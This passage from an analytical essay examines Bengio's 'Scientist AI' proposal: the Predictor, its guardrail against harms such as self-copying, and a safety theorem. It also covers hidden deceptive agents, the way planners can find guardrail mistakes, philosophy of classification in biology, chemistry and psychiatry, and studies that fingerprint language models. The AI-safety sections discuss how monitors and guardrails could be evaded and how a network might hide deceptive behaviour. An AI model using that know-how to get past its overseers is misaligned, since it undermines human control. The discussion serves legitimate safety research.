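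"Simulator" is therefore a reasonable name for a model after its first stage of training. The name is much less informative about the products developers sell, which have been through several more stages.

### How a Scientist AI would work

Readers of janus's essay noticed that a text predictor, if asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, would write what people say about curing it. Someone suggested labelling every training text with its date and source, so that users could ask for a highly cited paper from 2040. Bengio has proposed a more thorough change, in which training separates what people say from what is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and a team called Safe Artificial Intelligence For Humanity, calls this design "Scientist AI" and presents it as a non-agentic foundation for safe superintelligence.

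*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in mathematical detail. The design's central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability Q(y | x) that y is true. The design has three main requirements.

First, developers have to *contextualise* the training data. They record most text as communication acts, meaning that a named source made some claim at a certain time and place. They reserve a separate factual form for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. If the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, developers record only that the website stated it. Whether the claim is true becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to give it a probability. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that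 might account for each record, and these must always include whether the claim is true.

Second, the training target has to be the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior and taking all the data into account. This target is P₀(y | x, D), where P₀ is the prior and D is the data. The training objective J is zero if the Predictor matches the target on every query, and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on evidence and not on the effects those answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

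Third, training may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions by checking whose forecasts turned out better after release, though they can add those outcomes to the data for a later Predictor as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, just as a tool can calculate what would happen if someone followed its advice.

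The third requirement is needed because accuracy alone doesn't prevent steering. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves one step left or right at each moment. The probability of a step to the right equals whatever forecast the Predictor publishes, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A Predictor could push the number towards 10 by forecasting that a step to the right is likely when the number is below 10 and unlikely when it is above, and its forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated.

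To rule this out, Bengio and colleagues define *consequence-invariance* as treating futures alike if the prior gives no reason to distinguish them. Left and right are symmetrical here, so a Predictor that forecasts a 70% chance of moving right from −5 must forecast a 70% chance of moving left from 5. It therefore can't pull the number towards 10 from both −5 and 5. It could still pull the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They require invariance only of the training process, since a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

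The first requirement may be the hardest to satisfy. On subjects such as people's motives, almost all the data are communication acts, so there are few verified facts to show the Predictor what the factual form means, and it might learn to report what experts would say. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the real facts instead, because a single fact can explain many claims from different sources. They suggest checking whether its answers stay consistent under paraphrase, translation and contradiction. Those checks would catch a Predictor that answers inconsistently, but one that had learned the expert consensus might pass them. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't yet provide an algorithm for it.

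### The theorem

The Predictor works behind a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of some harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)).) If the answer would raise the probability of H from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it.

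Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a second limit over the whole period of use. Their theorem bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor at any given step:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R and C are defined by sorting Predictors into narrow bands by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If at most one in a trillion Predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If training could multiply it by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

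The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most C × R, so the share across all bands is also at most C × R. As Bengio and colleagues say, the theorem is just algebra once we grant that C is limited. The safety argument therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small.

They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. To allow that harm, it would have to misjudge perhaps 100 replies to each of 100 users, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

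This figure is only an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the intuition behind it assumes that mistakes don't share a cause. If 1% of Predictors wrongly considered a certain kind of flattery harmless, that one misunderstanding might account for all 10,000 mistakes, and the share of dangerous Predictors would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors line up with directions in which the objective barely changes.

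The guardrail's rule also matters here. An untrained Predictor that gives every statement a probability of 50% would assign the same risk to releasing a reply as to withholding it. A guardrail based only on the difference between those risks would let every reply through, while one that blocked any reply with a high absolute risk would stop them all. R covers every band, including the worst, so it has to account for such Predictors even though nobody would knowingly use one. If they are common before training and the chatbot is harmful, R would be large and the bound useless for that case.

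The ban on rewarding consequences is the reason to expect C to be small. If training never favours a Predictor for what its answers bring about, it does not directly favour the dangerous ones. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that training does reward. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for such features by testing whether quantities that guide training, such as gradients, can pick out a stand-in for the dangerous group among Predictors with similar scores.

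This part of the argument is plausible, but very hard to check where it matters most. In the interview, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck. But training can give a network abilities it lacked at the start, such as weather forecasting, so the initial rarity of a harmful pattern is reassuring only if training doesn't make it common. For a well-trained Predictor, C compares it with untrained Predictors that happen to be equally accurate, and nobody will ever find one by drawing networks at random. Bengio and colleagues accept that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

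People who doubt that C is small can fall back on a different argument, that if training went on until the Predictor matched the posterior, the Predictor would be safe in the limit without any assumption about C. But real training stops before then. Both arguments also require the posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail, which the rule for single answers doesn't ensure. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05 and the increases added up, the probability could go from 0.01% to about 1.5%, even though every answer stayed below a threshold of 0.1.

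The theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than by what is true, so it doesn't cover hazards that don't show up in the data. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries and interactions between several Predictors.

### Hidden agents and hidden knowledge

Hubinger's worry about training applies to the Predictor too. Training could produce a network containing an agent that gives accurate answers almost everywhere and false ones when it matters. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an agent would have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, and that any Predictor that does so already counts as dangerous under the theorem, whatever the cause. This is a fair reply to the claim that they have overlooked hidden agents, but it doesn't show that hidden agents are rare. How rare they are again depends on C and R.

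A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what it represents internally. The Explainer helps because it has to state in ordinary language the hidden facts it relies on, and training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network might represent things that never appear in an explanation. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the Predictor may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety. For a guardrail, though, withholding knowledge is harmless only if the Predictor expresses uncertainty when it does so. If it internally represents an action as dangerous but confidently calls it safe, we would call that a lie, and ruling it out depends on the rest of the argument.

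### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system, even if the Predictor itself is not an agent. They leave the safety of such systems to future work. Simple software can turn the Predictor into an agent by querying it for how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal, then carrying out the best one. The same step separates Karnofsky's agent from his tool.

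Some critics therefore thought the design too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio now presents this as an advantage because customers want agents. He told 80,000 Hours that a modified form of training can give an agent the same kind of guarantee. The main danger is that a planner will find the guardrail's mistakes. A guardrail that wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000 would look excellent on a random sample, but a planner that tried 100,000 harmful plans would find about ten that got through.

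Bengio proposes using one network as both planner and guardrail and training the two together, so that the planner doesn't learn to favour actions where the guardrail is uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the system would reject actions when that estimate is low. This seems better than training a planner against a fixed guardrail, but it relies on the network being uncertain where it is wrong, and networks can be confident in wrong answers.

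Using the Predictor to guard somebody else's agent is harder. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent, and that if the Scientist AI were equally powerful, there would be little reason to use the untrusted agent. Bengio concedes that a fully adversarial case is hopeless because no guardrail is perfect. He offers the guardrail as a way to reduce risk while researchers develop the safe agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the Predictor a similarly limited role. For example, if an agent proposed to install a software patch, the system would compare the Predictor's forecasts with safety limits before allowing the installation, and other, partly independent controls would supplement those forecasts.

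*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further and argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method would fall short in theory and practice. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, also reports a worry that companies are advancing so quickly and spending so much that the design may arrive too late to matter.

Bengio replies that developers can keep their existing networks and training techniques, changing only the objective and the way they process the data, so the cost should be similar. Running the system as a separate monitor, as capable as the AI it monitors, would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio also wants to build rough versions early, but admits that the mathematics probably won't apply to them because they won't meet all its conditions.

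In the full "Scientist AI" design, the Predictor doesn't start from an existing language model. Fine-tuning such a model is one of the quicker ways to demonstrate the idea and a reasonable way to do research, but it changes what we can infer from the name "Scientist AI". The existing model may already have picked up human drives from its training text. Dangerous Predictors could then be common from the start, and R would no longer be small. The fine-tuned version might be more honest than today's models, but evaluators would have to test it to find out.

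## Whether a classification that cannot be refuted can still predict

On the inductive view, we should keep using a classification that has predicted well even if no observation could refute it, while on a strict falsificationist view such a classification isn't scientific. Biologists, chemists and psychiatrists have worked with classifications that are at least very hard to refute. Their experience suggests that such a classification can predict well, as long as the particular predictions people draw from it can turn out wrong.

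### Similarity and descent in biology

In the 1930s the British botanist John Gilmour argued that a natural classification serves many purposes because it supports many inductions. Dividing plants into trees, shrubs and herbs may suit a gardener, but a botanist who knows only that a plant is a shrub can infer little about its flowers or chemistry. Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath later turned Gilmour's idea into a procedure called numerical taxonomy. A biologist records as many traits as possible for each organism, gives them all equal weight, calculates how similar each pair is, and groups the most similar organisms together.

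The German entomologist Willi Hennig grouped organisms by descent instead, in a book published in 1950 and translated into English in 1966. According to *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, Hennig wanted every group to be a *clade*, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants, and looked for clades using shared *derived* traits, which first appeared in the group's own ancestor. A backbone, for example, doesn't show that bats are more closely related to mice than to frogs, because all three inherited it from a much earlier ancestor.

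The two methods can put the same animal in different groups. A crocodile looks more like a lizard than like a bird, but it is more closely related to birds. Lizards are a good basis for predicting a crocodile's skin but not its heart, which has four chambers like a bird's rather than three like a lizard's. Numerical taxonomists could reply that they would record hearts as well as skin. But then the groups depend on which traits are recorded, and Gilmour wanted a classification that also predicts traits nobody has listed yet. Descent has an advantage here because animals inherit many traits together, including ones that biologists haven't examined. *Essentialism and natural kinds* therefore counts clades as projectible.

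### A four-species tree

Biologists usually have to infer descent from traits, and the traits often conflict. Suppose we want to know which two of a bat, a mouse and a robin are most closely related, and we already know that the frog's ancestors split off before those three diverged. The bat and the mouse both have fur, produce milk and have three small bones in each middle ear, but the bat and the robin both have wings. The frog has none of these traits.

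Three trees are possible, one for each choice of closest relatives. The table gives the minimum number of evolutionary changes needed to explain each trait under each tree.

| | Bat and mouse closest | Bat and robin closest | Mouse and robin closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Milk | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Three ear bones | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wings | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 8 |

If the bat and the mouse are closest, fur need only have evolved once, in an ancestor they share. Wings need two changes. Either they evolved separately in the bat's line and the robin's, or they evolved in an ancestor of all three animals and the mouse's line lost them. Biologists call either pattern *homoplasy*. Wings add a step to the first tree but don't refute it, because a trait can evolve twice or be lost.

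The rule of *parsimony* is to choose the tree with the fewest steps, which here is the first tree. But no combination of traits could have ruled that tree out. If the bat had shared all four traits with the robin, the first tree would have needed eight steps and the second only four. We would then have chosen the second tree, though the first would still have been possible.

### Whether biologists falsify trees or compare them

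In *Karl R. Popper, Systematics, and Classification*, Wiley (1975) argued that Popper's philosophy supports Hennig's method. Wiley was replying to Walter Bock and other biologists of a rival school, who also cited Popper. On his account, a trait that conflicts with a tree is a potential falsifier of it, and the most parsimonious tree is the one that the evidence falsifies least.

Matt Cartmill objected in 1981 that falsification doesn't come in degrees. In the example, wings conflict with the first tree, fur with the second, and every trait with the third. If a conflict proves a tree false, then all three are false, but one of them must be true.

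Farris (1983), in *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis*, replied that Cartmill had confused falsifying a theory with proving it false. Popper held only that when an observation contradicts a theory, one of the two must be wrong. If every tree has a falsifier, some of the falsifiers must be homoplasies. Anyone who accepts a tree has to dismiss each conflicting trait as a homoplasy, usually with no evidence except the tree itself. Farris called such a dismissal an ad hoc hypothesis. Popper wanted scientists to make as few of these as possible, and parsimony picks the tree that needs the fewest.

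Critics also complained that parsimony assumes homoplasy is rare. Farris replied that when statisticians fit a straight line to scattered points, they choose the line that minimises the scatter, but they don't assume there is little of it. Minimising something doesn't by itself presuppose that it is rare. But parsimony can still favour a wrong tree when some lines of descent change much faster than others, as Joseph Felsenstein had already proved in 1978.

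*Popper and phylogenetics, a misguided rendezvous* (Vogt 2014) rejects the appeal to Popper altogether. Given that species descend with modification, a tree is compatible with every distribution of traits, so none could falsify it. Biologists don't invent homoplasy as an excuse after a prediction fails, since they know before comparing any traits that it can happen. The distribution of fur and wings refutes the combined claim that both traits evolved only once and that neither was ever lost, but it doesn't refute a tree. As in Duhem's argument about experiments, we know that some part of the combined claim is false but not which part.

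Other biologists compare trees by how probable each one makes the observed traits, and some of them have also cited Popper. Vogt shows that this method fits poorly with Popper's formula for corroboration. Popper wrote that evidence supports a hypothesis significantly only if the hypothesis raises the probability of that evidence by much more than one half. In a typical study of descent, the natural logarithm of the probability of the data is between −20,000 and −50,000, whereas the logarithm of one half is about −0.69. By Popper's standard, then, no set of traits would significantly support any tree.

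That seems to be a problem with the standard and not with the biology. Any long and detailed record is very improbable on every hypothesis, and what matters is how much more probable one hypothesis makes it than another. Suppose that each extra change makes the traits in the table ten times less probable. The five-step tree then beats the seven-step tree by a factor of 100, however improbable the traits are on both. (This treats the traits as independent, so the factor would be smaller if fur and milk tended to evolve together.)

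Vogt concludes that biologists compare trees rather than falsify them, and that they should stop citing Popper to defend their methods. The first conclusion is hard to dispute. Even *Refuting phylogenetic relationships*, which tries to reject proposed clades outright, struck a reviewer as more like "chipping away at the space of possible hypotheses" than like Popper's falsification.

Biologists can still use a tree to make predictions that fail or succeed. A mouse's mature red blood cells have no nucleus, while a robin's do. Anyone who accepts the first tree should expect a bat's to lack nuclei too, and under a microscope they do. If the bat's cells had contained nuclei, the prediction would have been wrong, but biologists could have kept the tree. Frogs' red blood cells also have nuclei, so the mouse's ancestors could have lost theirs after splitting off from the bat's. That would be one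 change on any of the three trees, so the result would not have favored either rival over the first.

None of this threatened the definition of a clade. The dispute over parsimony was about assignments, such as whether bats belong with mice. Biologists can test an assignment only by comparing it with rival assignments, but a single observation can count strongly against a generalisation, such as the one about blood cells. So a strict falsificationist who rejected the trees because nobody can refute them would also lose a good source of refutable predictions.

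### Mendeleev's gaps

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic mass so that those with similar chemistry fell into the same group. In his 1871 table, he left spaces under aluminium and silicon for undiscovered elements, with predicted masses of 68 and 72 (Catalyst, 2016). He called the first eka-aluminium and worked out its properties from those of its neighbours. In 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered the element and named it gallium.

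| | Predicted for eka-aluminium | Measured for gallium |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic mass | 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (g/cm³) | About 6 | 5.9 |
| Melting point | Low | 29.8 °C |
| Oxide | Two metal atoms to three of oxygen | Two metal atoms to three of oxygen |
| Chloride | Evaporates easily | Evaporates easily |

At first the density seemed wrong. Lecoq de Boisbaudran reported 4.7, and Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, which could have been an excuse. Lecoq de Boisbaudran checked by purifying the metal and measuring again, and got 5.9. According to *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, scientists had been sceptical of Mendeleev's predictions until then. Nobody had before correctly predicted both the existence and the properties of an undiscovered element. Chemists later found scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886, which filled two more of the gaps.

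How strongly gallium supports the periodic table depends on what other schemes could have predicted. *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions* (Akeroyd, 2010) presents evidence that Lecoq de Boisbaudran had predicted gallium, and Per Teodor Cleve scandium, using an older method based on *triads*. A triad is a set of three similar elements in which the middle one has roughly the average mass of the other two. The average mass of aluminium and indium, using modern values, is 70.9, which is slightly closer to gallium's mass than Mendeleev's prediction of 68. But their average density is only 5.0, so a chemist using simple averages would have predicted gallium's density less accurately than Mendeleev did. Mendeleev's prediction of the mass therefore gives little reason to prefer the table to triads, though his prediction of the density gives more.

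Mendeleev's other predictions did less well. *Mendeleev's predictions* (2018) counts eleven besides the three famous ones, all made in little detail and with mixed results. It attributes the failures mainly to his rigid adherence to the table's structure and to the lanthanides, a run of very similar metals that he never managed to place. His 1869 table implied a heavier relative of titanium and zirconium, but in 1871 he put lanthanum, a lanthanide, in that position. Chemists found the missing element, hafnium, in 1923, so the generalisation about the group was sound and the mistake was assigning lanthanum to it.

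None of these failures refuted the table, and it is hard to see what could have. Nobody can strictly refute the claim that there is an undiscovered element with a mass of about 68, because the next ore might contain it. If gallium's density had really been 4.7, Mendeleev could have said that gallium was not eka-aluminium and that eka-aluminium was still undiscovered.

Argon, announced in 1894, was a bigger surprise. It seemed to form no compounds, so it did not belong in any existing group, and its atomic mass of 39.9 put it between potassium and calcium, where the table had no gap. Mendeleev at first suspected that it was a form of nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule. After the British chemist William Ramsay found helium on Earth in 1895, chemists gave the unreactive gases a column of their own.

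Adding a column to the table was progressive in Lakatos's terms, because chemists could use the new column to make predictions. In 1897 Ramsay argued that there should be an unknown gas between helium and argon, with a mass of about 20. The next year he and Morris Travers found neon, whose mass is 20.2. Apart from such predictions, adding a column looks just like the defence that a falsificationist should distrust, since the table could apparently absorb any new element in this way.

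Mendeleev used the same column to predict gases lighter than helium that don't exist. One of them, coronium, was meant to explain a green line in the light from the Sun's corona. Physicists later traced the line to iron atoms that had lost half their electrons. Before anyone checked, the arguments for neon and coronium would have looked quite similar. So correct predictions in one part of a classification are only weak evidence for predictions at its edges, where there are no neighbours on one side.

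Argon also exposed a problem with the table's definition. Its atomic mass is greater than potassium's, but its chemistry puts it before potassium. Tellurium and iodine are out of order in the same way, and Mendeleev wrongly blamed a bad measurement of tellurium. In 1913 the British physicist Henry Moseley used X-rays to give each element a whole number, now known to be its number of protons, and chemists began ordering the elements by that number instead. This removed the exceptions to the generalisation that chemical properties recur in order of mass, although the old definition itself had not been false. The new order also made the table easier to test, because chemists can use whole numbers to count the elements missing between two known ones.

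### Validity and usefulness in psychiatry

Psychiatrists usually have to define a disorder by its symptoms because they don't know its cause. In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970), Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five ways to check whether a diagnosis picks out a real illness:

1. Describe the clinical picture, including symptoms, typical patients and common triggers.
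2. Look for differences in laboratory and psychological tests.
3. Exclude patients who may have some other disorder.
4. Follow patients over time to see whether they keep the same diagnosis and have similar outcomes.
5. Study their relatives to see whether the disorder runs in families.

Follow-up and family studies are especially informative because they concern facts that aren't in the list of symptoms. When Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia, they found that these studies separated patients with a good prognosis from those with a poor one. They concluded that the patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia.

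Guze, Cloninger and colleagues (1983), in *A Follow-up and Family Study of Schizophrenia*, later carried out this kind of test on 500 patients of a clinic in St Louis. The researchers made the follow-up and family assessments without knowing the original diagnosis. Most patients who met the criteria for schizophrenia at the start kept the diagnosis for many years. If they hadn't, that would have been evidence against the generalisation that schizophrenia is a lasting condition.

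Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, accept that such findings are useful but deny that they reveal separate illnesses. When a disorder was more common among patients' relatives, Robins and Guze took this as strong evidence of a distinct illness, but it is equally compatible with a trait that varies continuously. Height, for example, runs in families, but this doesn't make tall people a separate kind.

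When their criteria failed to predict every outcome, or when the family studies overlapped, Robins and Guze said the criteria needed further refinement. Kendell and Jablensky point out that there may be no boundary between the good and poor prognoses, in which case no refinement would succeed. Someone who responds to every failure by refining the criteria never has to give up the belief that the illness is distinct.

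Kendell and Jablensky propose a stricter test. A diagnosis defined by symptoms is *valid* only if few people fall between it and other disorders or normal health. They call this gap a *zone of rarity*, an idea they adapted from Sneath's work on bacteria. A diagnosis defined by something more fundamental, such as a gene or a change in tissue, is valid if that feature clearly distinguishes it from similar conditions. Huntington's disease qualifies because a patient either has the abnormal gene or doesn't. The cause need not be known. Pathologists could recognise the spongy brain tissue of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease before anyone suspected that misfolded proteins called prions caused it.

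A diagnosis is either valid in this sense or not, whatever the context, but its *utility* comes in degrees and depends on who is using it and why. A diagnosis is useful if it gives a doctor worthwhile information about the likely course of an illness or its response to treatment. The concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer.

By 2003, most attempts to show that few patients fall between related disorders (that is, to find "zones of rarity") had failed, although Kendell and Jablensky thought that most of the necessary studies had not yet been done. In *Psychiatric classifications*, Jablensky (2016) again reported little evidence of natural boundaries between most disorders. But psychiatrists still find many of these diagnoses useful for predicting relapse and choosing treatment. Unlike the biological trees, which predict but cannot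 be refuted, these diagnoses predict even though the claim that the disorders are separate can be tested and has mostly failed the tests so far.

A category with no gap at its boundary can still predict, but usually less well than the measurement behind it. Suppose patients' scores on some scale are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no zone of rarity, and the risk of relapse rises steadily with the score from 0% to 40%. If doctors draw a line at 50, the diagnosis is informative, because patients above the line have an average risk of 30% and those below it 10%. But it misleads near the line. A patient who scores 49 has a risk of 19.6% and one who scores 51 has a risk of 20.4%, though their groups average 10% and 30%. Doctors who know the score should therefore use it instead of the label.

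Psychiatrists use the word "valid" in different ways. Robert Spitzer, the main architect of the third edition of the DSM, the American diagnostic manual, called a diagnosis valid to the extent that it conveys useful information not contained in its definition. That is close to what Kendell and Jablensky mean by utility, and to what Mill wanted from a Kind. *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* adds that psychiatrists often slide from "validated", meaning supported by evidence, to "valid", meaning real. A patient who hears that a diagnosis has been validated may reasonably think researchers have found a distinct disease, when they may have found only that the label helps predict relapse.

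How impressive a prediction is also depends on the definition. Kendell and Jablensky note that the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcomes particularly well, largely because it already requires the illness to have lasted for some time, so part of its apparent success is built into the definition. A broader definition of a "schizophrenia spectrum" predicts outcomes less well but picks out a condition that is more strongly inherited. Neither definition is the true one, and genetics researchers have good reason to prefer the broader one.

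Explicit criteria made psychiatrists' diagnoses much more consistent, at least in research. But two psychiatrists can agree perfectly about who meets a list of criteria even if the list doesn't correspond to a distinct disorder. This is why Robins and Guze also wanted follow-up and family studies.

### A diagnostic manual for AI

Nell Watson and Ali Hessami have tried to write a similar manual for AI systems. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) lists 32 "dysfunctions", such as Obsessive-Computational Disorder, in which a system gets stuck in pointless loops of reasoning. Watson and Hessami say the comparison with mental illness is only an analogy, and that one benefit of the scheme is that it helps people anticipate new failures.

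The researchers' evidence concerns how consistently people assign the diagnoses. Twelve of their colleagues read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose the best diagnosis for each from a list of three. On average, they gave the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. Agreement between two who described themselves as experts had a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

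These figures are less impressive than they sound. The participants' own votes decided which answer was the most popular, so 12 people guessing at random would have matched it about 48% of the time. Some descriptions also gave the answer away. One ended with researchers concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the three options was explained as "Lies about its own reasoning process". A different description covered a caching error that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. This looks like the kind of simple software bug that the manual is supposed to exclude.

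Watson and Hessami call the study preliminary and recommend following models across generations. Until someone does, we have some evidence that people can apply these diagnoses consistently, but none that a model will keep its diagnosis or that the diagnosis helps predict what else will go wrong.

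## Whether AI systems form groups that behave alike

We can look for gaps between AI models much as Kendell and Jablensky looked for gaps between mental disorders. Models might form separate *types*, with few models in between. They might vary along continuous *dimensions*, as people do in height, so that any line between groups is arbitrary. Or they might form a *tree*, in which models behave alike to the extent that they share ancestors. If models form types, testing a few members of each might be enough. If they vary along dimensions, an evaluator would have to measure where every new model falls. If they form a tree, the evaluator would first need to find out which model the developer started from.

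### Favourite numbers

Language models are bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max chose 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner used such habits to fingerprint models. The full test put ten such questions, including naming a random animal and flipping a coin, to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each, and collected 326,047 answers for $34.44.

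The distance between two models is 0 if their answers have the same frequencies and 1 if they have no answers in common. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models, so each model's pattern of answers is fairly stable.

Bruckner then guessed each model's family from its nearest neighbour. The guess was right for 59.5% of the 163 models that had a relative in the collection, compared with 18.4% by chance. Accuracy varied widely between families. The method correctly identified 83% of the GLM models, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, and never labelled another model as GLM. It identified only 58% of the Claude models, and nearly half of the models it labelled as Claude were not Claude models.

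Yet when Bruckner used a clustering algorithm to divide all the models into 19 groups, one for each family label, the groups barely matched the families. The measure of agreement was the *adjusted Rand index*, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether the two classifications put that pair together:

index = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that both classifications put in the same group, and E is the value of S expected by chance, given the sizes of the groups. M is the average of the number of pairs that each classification puts in the same group. Identical classifications score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Bruckner's groups scored 0.023.

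The two results may seem contradictory, but a small invented example shows how both can hold. Suppose three families of four models each lie along a line at these positions:

| Family | Positions |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 100 |
| C | 9, 10, 11, 200 |

For 10 of the 12 models, the nearest neighbour is in the same family. But an algorithm that keeps merging the closest groups until three remain doesn't recover the families, because there are no gaps between them. It puts the models at 100 and 200 in groups of their own and the other ten together. The families contain 18 pairs of models and the algorithm's groups contain 45, with 12 in common. Chance alone would give 12.3, so the adjusted Rand index is about −0.01.

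Bruckner gives a similar explanation, that family resemblance is local, but also attributes the result partly to the labels, because seventeen models from unrelated companies were labelled "other" and several families had only one member. The "other" label can't explain much, because it accounts for only about 11% of the pairs that share a label. Families therefore seem useful for guessing about a model's closest relatives, but they don't divide the whole population into groups that behave alike.

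A model's name may also be a poor guide to its family. Nvidia developed one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but its fingerprint was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to a Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers typically are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical match, not an accusation. The same model can also differ depending on which company serves it. In 10 of 34 comparisons between providers, the two versions of a model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

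Bruckner accessed all of these models through one online marketplace and had to leave out those that always reason before answering. A model's favourite number, like the stamen counts Linnaeus used to classify plants, may also be easy to measure without predicting much else.

### A map of 10,000 answers

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) compared models on more substantial questions. They gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. Another model turned each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. The distance between two models was the average distance between their answers to the same prompt.

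For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, compared with about five expected by chance. But the number depends on how similarity is measured. Qiao and colleagues also tried a measure that ignores which prompt each answer belongs to and compares only how a model's answers are spread out relative to each other. Only 14 models then had a nearest neighbour from their own family, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's nearest neighbour was Qwen3.7 Max.

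Families also seem to be getting closer together. Models released later tended to have a smaller average distance from other families, with a correlation of about −0.52. The trend was nearly the same when Qiao and colleagues used three other models to turn answers into numbers. If the trend continues, knowing a model's family will be less useful for predicting its answers.

There are several reasons to be cautious about that trend. GPT-2, from 2019, is both the oldest model and the least like the others, so it alone tilts the trend line. Each model was also compared with models of every age, not only those released around the same time. Most importantly, many of the prompts have a correct answer, so models will become more alike just by getting more answers right. Two models could come to give the same answers to school mathematics questions and still respond very differently to a user who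 wants help with something dangerous.

### Cooperation and betrayal

Games are a better test of such differences, because a player can often make more than one reasonable choice. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games in 51,906 trials. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

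The models hardly differed in games that reward players for coordinating their choices, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer's name helped predict a model's cooperation rate in some cases but not others. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%.

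Affonso found a similar contrast in the words the models used to explain their choices. A *silhouette score* compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. It is close to 1 when the model is much closer to its own group and negative when it is closer to the other. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's about −0.60, and the average over all developers was 0.001. When Anthropic's models were excluded, models from the same developer were no closer to each other than to other developers' models.

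Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training method may produce more consistent habits, but notes that the data can't establish the cause. A simpler explanation for at least part of the contrast is that all six Anthropic models were versions 4.5 or 4.6, while OpenAI's ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Cooperation can change a great deal between generations, so older Claude models might have varied widely too. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

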